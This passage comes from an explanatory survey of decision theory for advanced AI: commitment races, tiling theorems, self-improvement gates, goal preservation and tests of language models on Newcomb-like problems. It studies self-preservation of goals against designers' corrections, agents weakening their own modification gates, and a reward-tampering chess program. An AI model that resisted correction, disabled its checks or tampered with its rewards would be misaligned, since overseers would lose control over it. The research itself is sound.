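Dai was less reassured, because humans often give in to threats, including empty ones, and an AI that learns from humans or defers to them may do no better. Exploitation could also become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, but a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's values and let that AI take over.

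DiGiovanni agrees that people can leave some of the problem to future AI, such as choosing a particular bargaining strategy, but argues against leaving all of it. Skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee skill at avoiding commitment races, and an early AI may enter one before it has thought carefully about them. Its developers may also build in bad commitments, perhaps by training it to insist on one standard of fairness without any safeguards. Even an AI that does what its developers intend could get into a conflict by following its incentives, so the developers need to know how large the risk is before deciding how cautiously to use it.

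DiGiovanni also doubts that all AI systems will converge on one correct decision theory, at least before they face very high-stakes decisions. An AI might reason well by its own standards and still take risks that its developers would consider reckless. Developers could instruct it to be cautious about such decisions and to consult humans, but those humans would need to understand the problem. Agents may also need time to make cooperative commitments credible, so waiting for an AI to discover the right ones could mean adopting them too late.

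## What has been proved about agents that would not rewrite themselves

A surrogate goal or a fair bargaining rule helps only while an agent keeps it. An AI that can edit its own code could delete either one, so researchers have looked for conditions under which an agent would not choose to rewrite itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove what they believe are the first published results of this kind for UDT. Their theorems assume that an agent uses the same probabilities for every decision, so they don't cover one whose probabilities change as it computes.

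### Trust between the stages of an agent

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent-moment that trusts later ones given one list may not trust them given a longer one.

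A property such as honesty is unlikely to tile on its own. Depending on its values and how it makes decisions, an honest AI might conclude that it would achieve more if its later versions could lie. A proof that honesty persists must therefore rely on the agent's other properties, and the proof fails if those can change, so tiling research usually deals with complete descriptions of how an agent decides.

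The definition also applies between different agents. People can trust an AI in this sense if they would have no reason to wish they had built it differently. An AI can trust people if it has no wish to interfere when they try to change it or shut it down, which AI researchers call corrigibility. The authors think tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice on either kind of trust.

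The theorems use the idea of an effective policy to compare agents that rewrite themselves with agents that don't. Suppose a robot buys a ticket each morning and travels home each evening. In the morning, it can buy a return ticket and rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will take the train. This self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart, in which the robot buys the same ticket but only pretends to use the soldering iron, so well that an observer can't tell the difference.

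We find the robot's effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its ordinary counterpart and adding to the policy the response that the self-modification would have forced. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions remain. Here, the effective policy is to buy a return ticket, pretend to solder and take the train. It produces the same outward behaviour as the original policy without any rewiring.

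In this model, every modification is certain to work, and its changes can't depend on the existing policy. The available actions also can't include endless chains of modifications, or pairs that force different responses in the same situation, because the effective policy would then be undefined.

### The Löbian obstacle for agents that rely on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard, such as being safe. Suppose such an agent considers building a successor that uses the same proof system on problems the agent has never seen. The agent can't check each of the successor's future proofs, so it would like to establish in advance that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

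Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble in Troll Bridge, prevents this. An agent that could vouch in this way for proofs of every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent agent can vouch for its successor's proof of a statement only if it can already prove that statement itself, which is little help when the successor has to settle new questions. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust one's successors the Löbian obstacle.

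*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a simple program that accepts any successor it can prove safe. The program fails to prove its own safety, but a small change to its design lets it trust itself.

Another approach is to stop requiring proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected value only has to expect its successor to do well, not prove that all the successor's conclusions are true. Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle but didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues try to show that some do, and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

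### UDT 1.1 and fair environments

Any proof that an agent has no reason to rewrite itself must exclude environments that reward rewriting for its own sake. Demski and colleagues call such environments unfair. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk another way, but it may not punish an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. They state this as follows:

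**Policy Fairness:** if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility under the prior.

Given this assumption, a short proof shows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. If a policy includes self-modifying actions, the agent could instead follow the corresponding effective policy, which includes none and is worth the same by Policy Fairness.

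Policy Fairness also excludes a common reason for a program to rewrite itself, which is to run faster or use less memory. Under this assumption only outward behaviour counts, so more efficient code has value only if it changes what the agent does. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewriting, so an agent that is indifferent between keeping its code and changing it could still change it, for instance by breaking ties at random.

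The authors also find the result unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses all its responses at once, so there is no later decision for an earlier stage to trust. Even if the agent repeats the whole calculation each time it acts, it does no significant reasoning about its other stages.

This theorem fails to meet a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed. Under their Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later stages will do and so has to base its trust in them on general facts about how they decide. Any agent that expects to become more capable is in this situation, since it would gain little from the extra capability if it could already predict all its later decisions.

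### UDT 1.0 without coordination failures

A UDT 1.0 agent considers one response at a time and may be uncertain about the others, which makes it a better candidate for a Vingean result. But it sometimes has a good reason to rewrite itself. In the two-button problem, it can end up pressing red twice for $5 when pressing green twice would earn $10. If it could press green on its first turn and rewire itself to press green on the second, it would do so. The second theorem in *Understanding Trust* excludes such cases with a further assumption:

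Policy Coordination means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's actual response.

The two-button agent violates this. Pressing green twice is better overall, but pressing green on either turn looks worse when the agent judges that turn separately.

If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The effective version of its policy is worth as much as the original, so by Policy Coordination each response in that version looks at least as good as the one the agent gives. None of those responses modifies the agent, so a self-modifying action can't look strictly better than every alternative.

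This proof assumes most of the agent's stability. The agent trusts itself because of what the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". It can be uncertain about its other responses, as the Vingean principle requires, but its trust doesn't come from reasoning about how it will choose them.

### Faith in Joint Argmax

The third theorem replaces these assumptions with five narrower ones, and the agent has to reason about its own decision procedure. The ticket example shows what they require. Suppose the robot assigns the following values to its ordinary options:

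| | Train home | Bus home |
|---|---|---|
| Return ticket | 10 | 6 |
| Single ticket | 7 | 8 |

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, in a different situation, and can't force another self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Buying a return and rewiring itself to take the train is worth the same as buying a return, pretending to rewire itself, and already having a policy of taking the train. |
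| Action Coordination | The robot is certain that the best evening choice, judged separately, belongs to the best combination of choices. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The robot is certain that in the evening it will do whatever the UDT 1.0 rule selects, though it needn't know what that is. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The robot values "buy the best ticket, then do whatever belongs to the best combination" at 10 or more. |

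("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)

Suppose the robot loses nothing by pretending to solder. Then Fine-Grained Fairness implies that buying a return ticket and rewiring itself is worth 10 to the robot. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the robot can also get at least 10 by buying the best ticket and then taking the evening action from the best combination. By Action Coordination, the UDT 1.0 rule will select that action in the evening, and the robot already knows that it will follow the rule. Buying the best ticket without fixing its evening action in advance is therefore worth at least 10, so the robot gains nothing by rewiring itself.

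Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose the robot hasn't worked out what it will choose in the evening and gives the train and the bus equal probability. If it uses the values in the table, a return ticket is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8, so it prefers to rewire itself and get 10. To avoid this, it must either be sure that it will take the train or think that if its calculation picks the bus, the bus will turn out to be just as good. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

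The agent's stability still has a better basis here than in the other theorems. The agent is certain only that its later choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, and it concludes from this that it doesn't need to interfere.

But the theorem allows very few modifications. Limited Self-Modification lets an action change only one response, whereas Garrabrant's planner may change a huge number when it chooses a program for its successor. The authors expect that they can relax this limit considerably, but think that realistic theorems about learning agents will still have some limits. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

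An appendix proves the same conclusion from a different pair of assumptions about faith and coordination. The agent must expect that learning how it will respond in one situation would never change its best response in another. The ticket example violates this condition, because a return ticket is best if the robot will take the train and a single is best if it will take the bus. The main version of the proof can accommodate the example. If the robot gives each choice a probability of one half, the train is worth 8.5 and the bus 7, while a return is worth 8 and a single 7.5. The train and the return ticket each look best separately, and they are also the best combination.

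Several of these assumptions require the agent to estimate its own future estimates. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant discuss the general difficulty that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its models have to fit inside that world. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a way for probabilities to refer to themselves without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out. Using it would make the theorem more rigorous but leave it somewhat unrealistic.

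### Agents whose probabilities change as they compute

In all four theorems, every stage of the agent evaluates its options with the same prior. In the setting of Garrabrant's argument, such an agent would still use the probabilities it had after ten seconds when it had computed for ten hours. If an early stage gives a digit of pi an even chance of being odd, so does the later stage that decides whether to pay Omega. Both favour paying, so the early stage has no reason to rewrite the later one.

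If each stage instead uses the best probabilities it has calculated so far, the early stage has the usual reason to bind the later one, so this agent doesn't tile. The theorems therefore give conditions under which an already updateless agent would stay updateless. They don't show that an agent that revises its probabilities would become updateless or stop wanting to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues don't recommend freezing an agent's earliest probabilities either, since a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent to ignore its later calculations only when doing so benefits it, and they illustrate this with a mugging that uses a biased coin. The agent considers every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

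Suppose all ten demonstration tosses land on the losing side. The probability that the next toss lands the same way is then 11/12. The agent's best choice depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

| What Omega bases its payment on | Best response after ten losing tosses |
|---|---|
| What the agent would do after this same demonstration | Refuse, because paying is worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 = −$0.83 |
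| How likely the agent is to pay, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen | Pay, as in the original problem |

UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both cases. The agent acts as if it had updated on the demonstration when Omega's prediction takes the demonstration into account, and otherwise ignores the demonstration. More generally, a UDT agent acts much as an updateful one would when its choice in one branch barely affects how well the other branches go or how likely they are. If the same held for the results of calculations, a bad early belief would do much less damage, because the agent would keep acting on that belief only where it saw a reason to.

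This is hard to extend to calculations because it is unclear what counts as an observation. Thinking for longer changes many of an agent's probabilities rather than just adding one new fact, so a policy would have to specify an action for every complete set of probabilities the agent might come to have. But at any given time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only a finite number of statements. A statement listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any of those, so the inductor has not assigned a probability to ending up with any particular set of beliefs.

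Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction adds rules for these very long statements, so that each change in the inductor's prices counts as an ordinary update on the new prices. For example, if a statement costs 50 cents today and the inductor expects it to cost either 80 or 20 cents tomorrow, the inductor must consider those two prices equally likely.

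The rules also allow a useless solution in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It would then have given any price change that did occur a probability of zero. The authors therefore think the inductor needs further rules. One candidate is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. Another, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general law should believe each instance of it to the same extent, including instances too long for it to have considered.

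*Understanding Trust* conjectures that some combination of these rules will lead to a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but it does not prove one. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski in 2023 produced no tiling theorem, only a version of UDT that the paper describes as not very good.

Demski has also worked on Garrabrant's idea of improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate, which might reduce the need for assumptions about coordination. In the two-button problem, an agent that could leave itself a message saying "I pressed green" would press green on its second turn without rewiring. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), his first informal proof sketch was wrong, and he then started over several times.

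### Replacing faith with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the most demanding assumption of the third theorem. It first considers the case where Faith in Joint Argmax falls short by at most ε. A self-modifying action can then look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. In the ticket example, the robot valued an open evening at 8 instead of 10, so ε was 2, which is also how much the robot expected to gain from rewiring itself.

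The note then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. The agent tests hypotheses that each specify a combination of choices and predict a reward, and it stops relying on those whose choices earn less than predicted. The note proves that the agent's average shortfall approaches zero. The agent can also be wrong about which choice is best or whether it will follow its own rule, so the note adds a term for each kind of error and gives conditions under which the average of each term also approaches zero. The agent's probabilities for events that matter to its decisions have to be right in the long run, and its reward estimates have to approach the true averages.

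An agent may still rewrite itself even if its average gain from doing so approaches zero, because a permanent rewrite needs to happen only once. Suppose the agent would gain 1 by rewriting itself in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and nothing in any other round. Over the first million rounds, seven rounds offer a gain, so the average is only 0.000007, but the agent already had reason to rewrite itself in round 1.

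The basic version of the result makes three further assumptions about the problems the agent faces. One is that the response with the highest true value is never a self-modifying one. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the proof then shows that the agent's estimates come to reflect it. Another is that a single action is best whatever the agent does elsewhere, which isn't true in the ticket example, where the best ticket depends on the journey home. The third is independence: the agent's choice in one situation tells it nothing about its choice in another. The note illustrates why independence matters even when one action is always best:

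| | With response 1 elsewhere | With response 2 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But suppose choosing A is a sign that the agent gives response 2 elsewhere, while choosing B is a sign that it gives response 1. The agent then values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and picks B. Assuming independence avoids this problem, but prevents the agent from treating one of its choices as evidence about another. A UDT 1.0 agent may need that kind of evidence to press green twice in the two-button problem.

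The note offers two ways to drop the independence assumption. In the first, the agent only has to find that its chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever it does elsewhere, so it may settle for a policy that isn't the best available. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of choices infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It doesn't need to try irreversible rewrites, because the robot can learn what a return ticket and a train journey are worth without using the soldering iron. If the average reward for each combination stays constant, the agent learns which one is best, and its average preference for rewriting itself approaches zero.

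This exploring version also doesn't require that one action is always best or that the best response leaves the agent unmodified. However, it doesn't help an agent that decides only once, and it assumes that the agent keeps its commitment to explore.

The agent's estimates change from one round to the next, which is an advance on a fixed prior. But within each round, the agent uses its current estimates to judge both the rewritten successor and the unmodified one, and it assumes it will use the same estimates for its later choices in that round. So the result doesn't show whether an agent in round 14 would trust its round 1,000,000 self, which has computed far more. That is the case that matters in counterlogical mugging. The note also keeps Limited Self-Modification and leaves open what happens if the successor runs its own logical inductor.

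### Whether an agent can recognise an improvement

Even if an agent wanted to rewrite itself, it might not be able to tell which rewrites are improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if updates can be arbitrary programs, no automated gate can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof assistant Lean has checked the paper's main theorems.

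For any given gate, the proof constructs a program that the gate misjudges. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0 and is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1 and would have been an improvement.

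Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in any list that contains one doesn't help. Making its decisions random doesn't help either, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and calculate which answer is more likely. Hiding the gate's code may stop someone from finding the program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human.

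The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If its proofs are sound, it never accepts a bad rewrite, but any agent that requires such a proof misses infinitely many good ones.

Both guarantees return if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and scores each by what it does within a fixed time. It can then run them all and compare the results. The program that runs the gate on itself is no longer a threat, because the gate takes longer than the time any single program is allowed. But an agent that improves its score on such a test can still get worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each program solves one more task within the time limit but one fewer overall. With ten tasks, the results are:

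| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update in this series speeds up one task and gives up another that would not have finished within the gate's time limit. No program tries to deceive the gate, but the loss goes undetected. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal it. Garrabrant's planner could have the same problem if it ranked programs by what they achieve within its own small budget.

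These results concern performance, not reflective stability. An agent may not want to change even though better programs exist, or it may want to change but be unable to check the result. Everitt and others asked in 2016 whether a rational agent would preserve its goals, taking the evaluation of outcomes as given. Moser and colleagues distinguish their own question from that one.

A related problem is how an agent that has learned a skill from a teacher can tell whether it still needs the teacher. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer for each number depends on its last three binary digits. The rule, which the agent doesn't know, selects some of those digits and gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher answers 0 for the number 3, 1 for 5 and 1 for 6. Two rules fit these answers,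 and they disagree about the number 1. The agent could have predicted the answer for 6 from the other two, so asking about 6 gave it no new information. If it had asked about 1 instead, the three answers would have determined all the others.

The agent in this example can tell when it has finished because it knows in advance what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract that knowledge from arbitrary programs. The agent may rewrite the part of itself that chooses questions, but it may not alter the component that checks whether each question is informative. The guarantee therefore depends on that component staying the same, and does not show that the agent would want to keep it that way.

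### Whether a modified agent can still learn

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree whenever that seems to improve its results. Repeated increases can bring it to degree 19, at which a polynomial can match any labelling of 20 distinct points, even a random one. If the learner has only 20 examples, a perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

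Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. They consider all the rules an agent could reach given how it actually modifies itself. When examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, the agent is guaranteed to learn from enough of them, whatever the source, if and only if this whole collection of rules has a finite VC dimension. The collection's VC dimension can be infinite even if each modified version's is finite.

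To keep an agent within bounds, they propose two gates that every modification must pass. It must reduce the error on a separate set of test examples by a sufficient margin, and the resulting rule must belong to a family whose flexibility has a fixed cap. Suppose the test error of every rule in the family is within 3 percentage points of its true error. If the agent accepts only modifications that lower the test error by at least 8 points, each one lowers the true error by at least 2 points. If the agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best rule in the family has 10%, it can accept at most ten modifications.

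This result is also about performance, and it holds only if the gates stay in place. An agent that chooses modifications by how useful they seem may have reason to weaken the gates, since they block changes it would otherwise make. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having someone outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to a gate to pass a similar test. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, because that test would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved it.

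Whether an agent would leave its gates unchanged is a question of reflective stability. The third theorem of *Understanding Trust* doesn't answer it, because the theorem covers only modifications that change a single decision, and weakening a gate could change many later decisions at once.

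## What this implies for predicting the goals of advanced AI

Nobody can examine an AI that doesn't exist yet, so it would help to know which features every advanced AI is likely to share. Reflective stability seems to offer a way to find them:

1. An agent with an unstable way of deciding will replace it when it can.
2. Capable agents will therefore end up with stable ways of deciding.
3. So we can predict what an advanced AI will be like from what stable agents have in common.

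The first two steps depend on conditions that some capable agents won't meet. The third step supports some predictions about how an AI will treat its goals, but hardly any about which goals it will have.

### Whether capable agents become stable

An agent with an unstable way of making decisions would, by definition, prefer a different one. It will act on that preference only if it can easily change its code and correctly predicts how it would behave otherwise. Garrabrant's claim about agents that gain computing power depends on similar conditions. Even when these conditions hold, the agent may be unable to tell which successors are improvements.

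Some agents are stable for uninteresting reasons. A naive chooser doesn't want to rewrite itself because it wrongly expects to carry out its plans. A CDT agent that expects never to meet a predictor or a copy of itself also sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself. If Omega turned up unexpectedly, both would refuse to pay, while a UDT agent with a suitable prior would pay. Knowing that an agent is stable therefore doesn't tell us whether it will pay Omega.

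An agent can also lose its stability. Tiling theorems cover a fixed list of modifications, and a more capable agent will find new ones. One commenter doubted that even an AI with great power over its own code could stay in control of itself without trade-offs. Thinking is useful because it leads to unexpected discoveries, so the AI would have to know enough about those discoveries in advance to stop them from destabilizing its goals.

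### When an agent keeps its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a formal version of this argument and find two designs for which the argument fails.

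In one model, an agent chooses an action at each step, along with the utility function it will have at the next step. For example, suppose a chess program receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

Suppose the program normally earns 0.6 per move, and each move counts for 90% as much as the one before. Continuing to play is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it rewrites its goal, it makes one more normal move and then plays carelessly, earning 0.1 per move. The three designs value the rewrite differently:

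| Design | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it sees that a later self with a different goal would act badly by its current one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function in the situations it reaches. It may adopt a policy that would act badly, but only in situations that can't arise.

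*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gave an earlier, weaker result. Its agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected utility, so it doesn't change itself in a tie, and it never finds a modification that meets this condition. The 2016 theorem still holds if a realistic agent breaks ties at random, but an ignorant agent has no such protection without Hibbard's rule.

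The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and that its observations don't depend on its modifications. The second assumption resembles Policy Fairness and excludes other agents that read the agent's code and respond to it. Such agents can give a realistic agent a reason to change its goal. For example, an AI that adopts a surrogate goal to make threats less harmful does so because it judges that the change serves its present goal. A more general version of the claim is therefore that a realistic agent changes its goal only when it judges that the change serves its present goal. Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine.

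An agent can also keep its goal while subverting what its designers intended. The chess program's utility function counts rewards, so the program might keep that function and alter the chessboard software to report a win after every move. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the rewards the program receives.

### What stability leaves open

The theorem applies whatever utility function the agent starts with. A realistic agent will keep its goal whether it wants to win at chess, cure diseases or fill the world with paperclips. We can therefore predict that it will resist attempts to change its goal, but we can't predict which goal an advanced AI will have.

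This resistance may be a serious problem for designers who specify the goal incorrectly, because a realistic agent will resist their later attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent built to learn its values may turn itself into one that doesn't, because its present values give it no reason to let them change. It may also remove its own habit of exploring. Suppose a chess program estimates that its favourite opening wins 60% of games and another wins 50%, and a rule makes it try the second in one game out of twenty. If it expects to learn nothing from these trials, it calculates that they lower its winning rate by half a percentage point, so it removes the rule. It then won't discover if the second opening actually wins 70% of games.

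Reflective stability also doesn't determine an agent's prior. Two updateless agents with the same goals can act differently forever because they started with different prior probabilities. In counterlogical mugging, for example, one may pay and the other refuse.

An observer may also be unable to separate an updateless agent's prior from its values. The agent judges a policy by multiplying the value of each outcome by its prior probability, so only the product affects its choice. Suppose an agent gives an odd digit a probability of 5% but cares 19 times as much about money if the digit is odd. The two cases then have equal weight (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1), so the agent makes the same choices as one that considers them equally likely and cares equally about money in both. This ambiguity stops mattering for updateful agents once they learn the digit, because only one case remains, but it continues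 to matter for updateless ones. Asking an updateless agent what it believes might resolve the ambiguity if it answers honestly.

### Whether a stable agent must maximise expected utility

We can badly misjudge what an updateless agent wants if we assume, as people often do, that each of its acts serves its goals given what it knows. Suppose Omega asks an AI for $10 every week because of the same losing coin toss, and the AI always pays. Someone who sees only these payments might conclude that the AI wants Omega to have money, and predict that it would also give Omega a gift. But the AI pays only because this policy had the highest expected value before the toss, and a gift would gain it nothing.

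An updateless agent of this kind still maximises expected utility when it chooses its policy, though a more radical argument is that it needn't. The usual case for expected utility rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions, independence, requires that an agent that prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefer a coin toss between A and any third gamble C to a coin toss between B and C.

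A common defence of independence is that agents who violate it make plans they later abandon. Suppose an agent scores a plan by averaging its expected payoff and its worst possible payoff. A light will turn red or green with equal probability. If it turns red, the agent can take a guaranteed 4 or a gamble that pays 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. If it turns green, the agent receives a fixed payment.

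| Payment if green | Score for planning to gamble | Score for planning to play safe | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25 | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | Gamble |
| 20 | (12.5 + 0)/2 = 6.25 | (12 + 4)/2 = 8 | Play safe |

The best response to a red light depends on what the agent would have received after a green one, which violates independence. An agent that updates on the red light counts only what can still happen, so it scores the gamble at 2.5 and the safe option at 4. When the green payment is 0, this agent plans to gamble but plays safe once it sees red. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy once and follows it, so it gambles. It never abandons its plan, so a defence of independence that relies on agents doing so doesn't apply to it.

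Some participants in forum discussions conclude that an updateless agent's preferences need not take the form of expected utility. The agent makes only one choice, from one prior, so it has no other choices to be consistent with. Kosoy's agents, which judge each policy by how it performs in the worst candidate environment, can keep to their plans without assigning a single probability to each environment.

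A defender of expected utility can answer that independence is a reasonable requirement even for someone who makes only one choice. They can also turn the argument against updatelessness: if it seems natural that an agent's separate acts should reflect one consistent set of preferences, a theory that connects those acts only through a single early choice may have left something out. Neither reply shows that an agent with other preferences would want to rewrite itself, so stability alone doesn't establish that advanced AIs will maximise expected utility.

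Developers may train models to maximize expected utility even if the models would not choose to do so themselves. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), from Microsoft, describes experiments on 20 datasets in which researchers first ask a model how likely various outcomes are. They then vary the value of each outcome and the wording of the problem, while keeping the evidence the same, and train the model to stick to its stated probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility. This made the model's decisions substantially more consistent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings that were not in the training data.

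### Soto's forecast

Martín Soto thinks an AI's degree of updatelessness may also depend on how it came about. There are endless rules between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and he sees no reason why all advanced agents should settle on the same one. Training might give an AI habits that generalise into one decision theory or another. Soto finds it conceivable that how a superintelligence deals with other superintelligences will depend largely on accidents of its history.

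He also asks which agents would survive competition, and compares updateless agents to reckless bettors. Suppose a bettor can stake any part of their money at even odds on a bet they win 60% of the time. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, more than six times the starting amount after ten bets, but also a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Staking 20% each time turns $100 into about $122 if the bettor wins six of the ten. Bettors who use this second strategy, called Kelly betting, tend to last longer.

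Soto compares an agent that commits to daring in Chicken, because it expects most others to yield, to a bettor. The agent does very well if its prior is right and crashes if it is wrong. An updateful agent sees what its rival has done and avoids the crash, but it may lose most of its resources to others that exploit it. Soto doesn't know which effect would dominate in AI training, in conflicts on Earth or between civilisations.

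The comparison is loose, because an updateless agent could also choose in advance to stake 20% of its money. The danger comes from a narrow or mistaken prior. If the true chance of winning is only 40%, even the cautious bettor loses about 6% of its money on a typical bet, and it will keep losing unless its policy allows for bad odds.

Soto informally estimates a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will converge on one clearly defined, high level of updatelessness and coordinate easily with each other. If this estimate applies to the whole combination, it is fairly modest, since four independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 41% chance of all being true. He adds that strong updateless commitments, as people now understand them, might be bad because they could lead to commitment races.

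The main opposing view, held by Yudkowsky, is that rational agents needn't fear information and needn't reward unfair commitments. If he is right, agents that think well enough may all reach much the same answer, and differences in their training would matter less. Soto grants that superintelligences might notice that most kinds of strategic thinking are safe before any race begins, but he doubts whether they would all start with priors that let them notice this in time.

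Another objection is that updatelessness matters only if others can predict an agent better than chance. Agents in conflict have a reason to make themselves hard to predict, for example by basing their choices on quantum random numbers. This may protect an agent from exploitation, but it wouldn't help in the counterfactual mugging, where the agent gets the $100 only if Omega predicts that it would pay. A UDT agent would pay in that case even if Omega's predictions were only weakly accurate.

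### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Language models are the closest available evidence, and researchers have begun to test them on such problems. The largest test, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of those right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly. Leading models can therefore work out what the theories recommend, but we can't infer from this which theory they would follow.

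When asked, most large language models seem to reject causal decision theory (CDT). In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven models from seven companies, and all of them took one box. It then reduced the closed box's prize from $1 million to $1,001, while the open box still held $1,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes.

A model that switches to taking both boxes could still be reasoning from principle, though the author suggests otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $991 on average, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010. EDT and UDT agents would therefore switch too, unless the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 did the same calculation and still took one box. The test was also informal, with only a few prompts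 per model, and some answers varied with the wording.

Such answers may not reflect how a model would act. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier check, warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In its pilot tests, models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma than to take one box, although the two problems are similar. A question about attitudes can also measure something other than the attitude it targets. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* discusses a question in which an assistant notices that a user's program will produce an AI that behaves more as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 said in all four trials that the assistant need not warn the user. This counts as the CDT answer, but it may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

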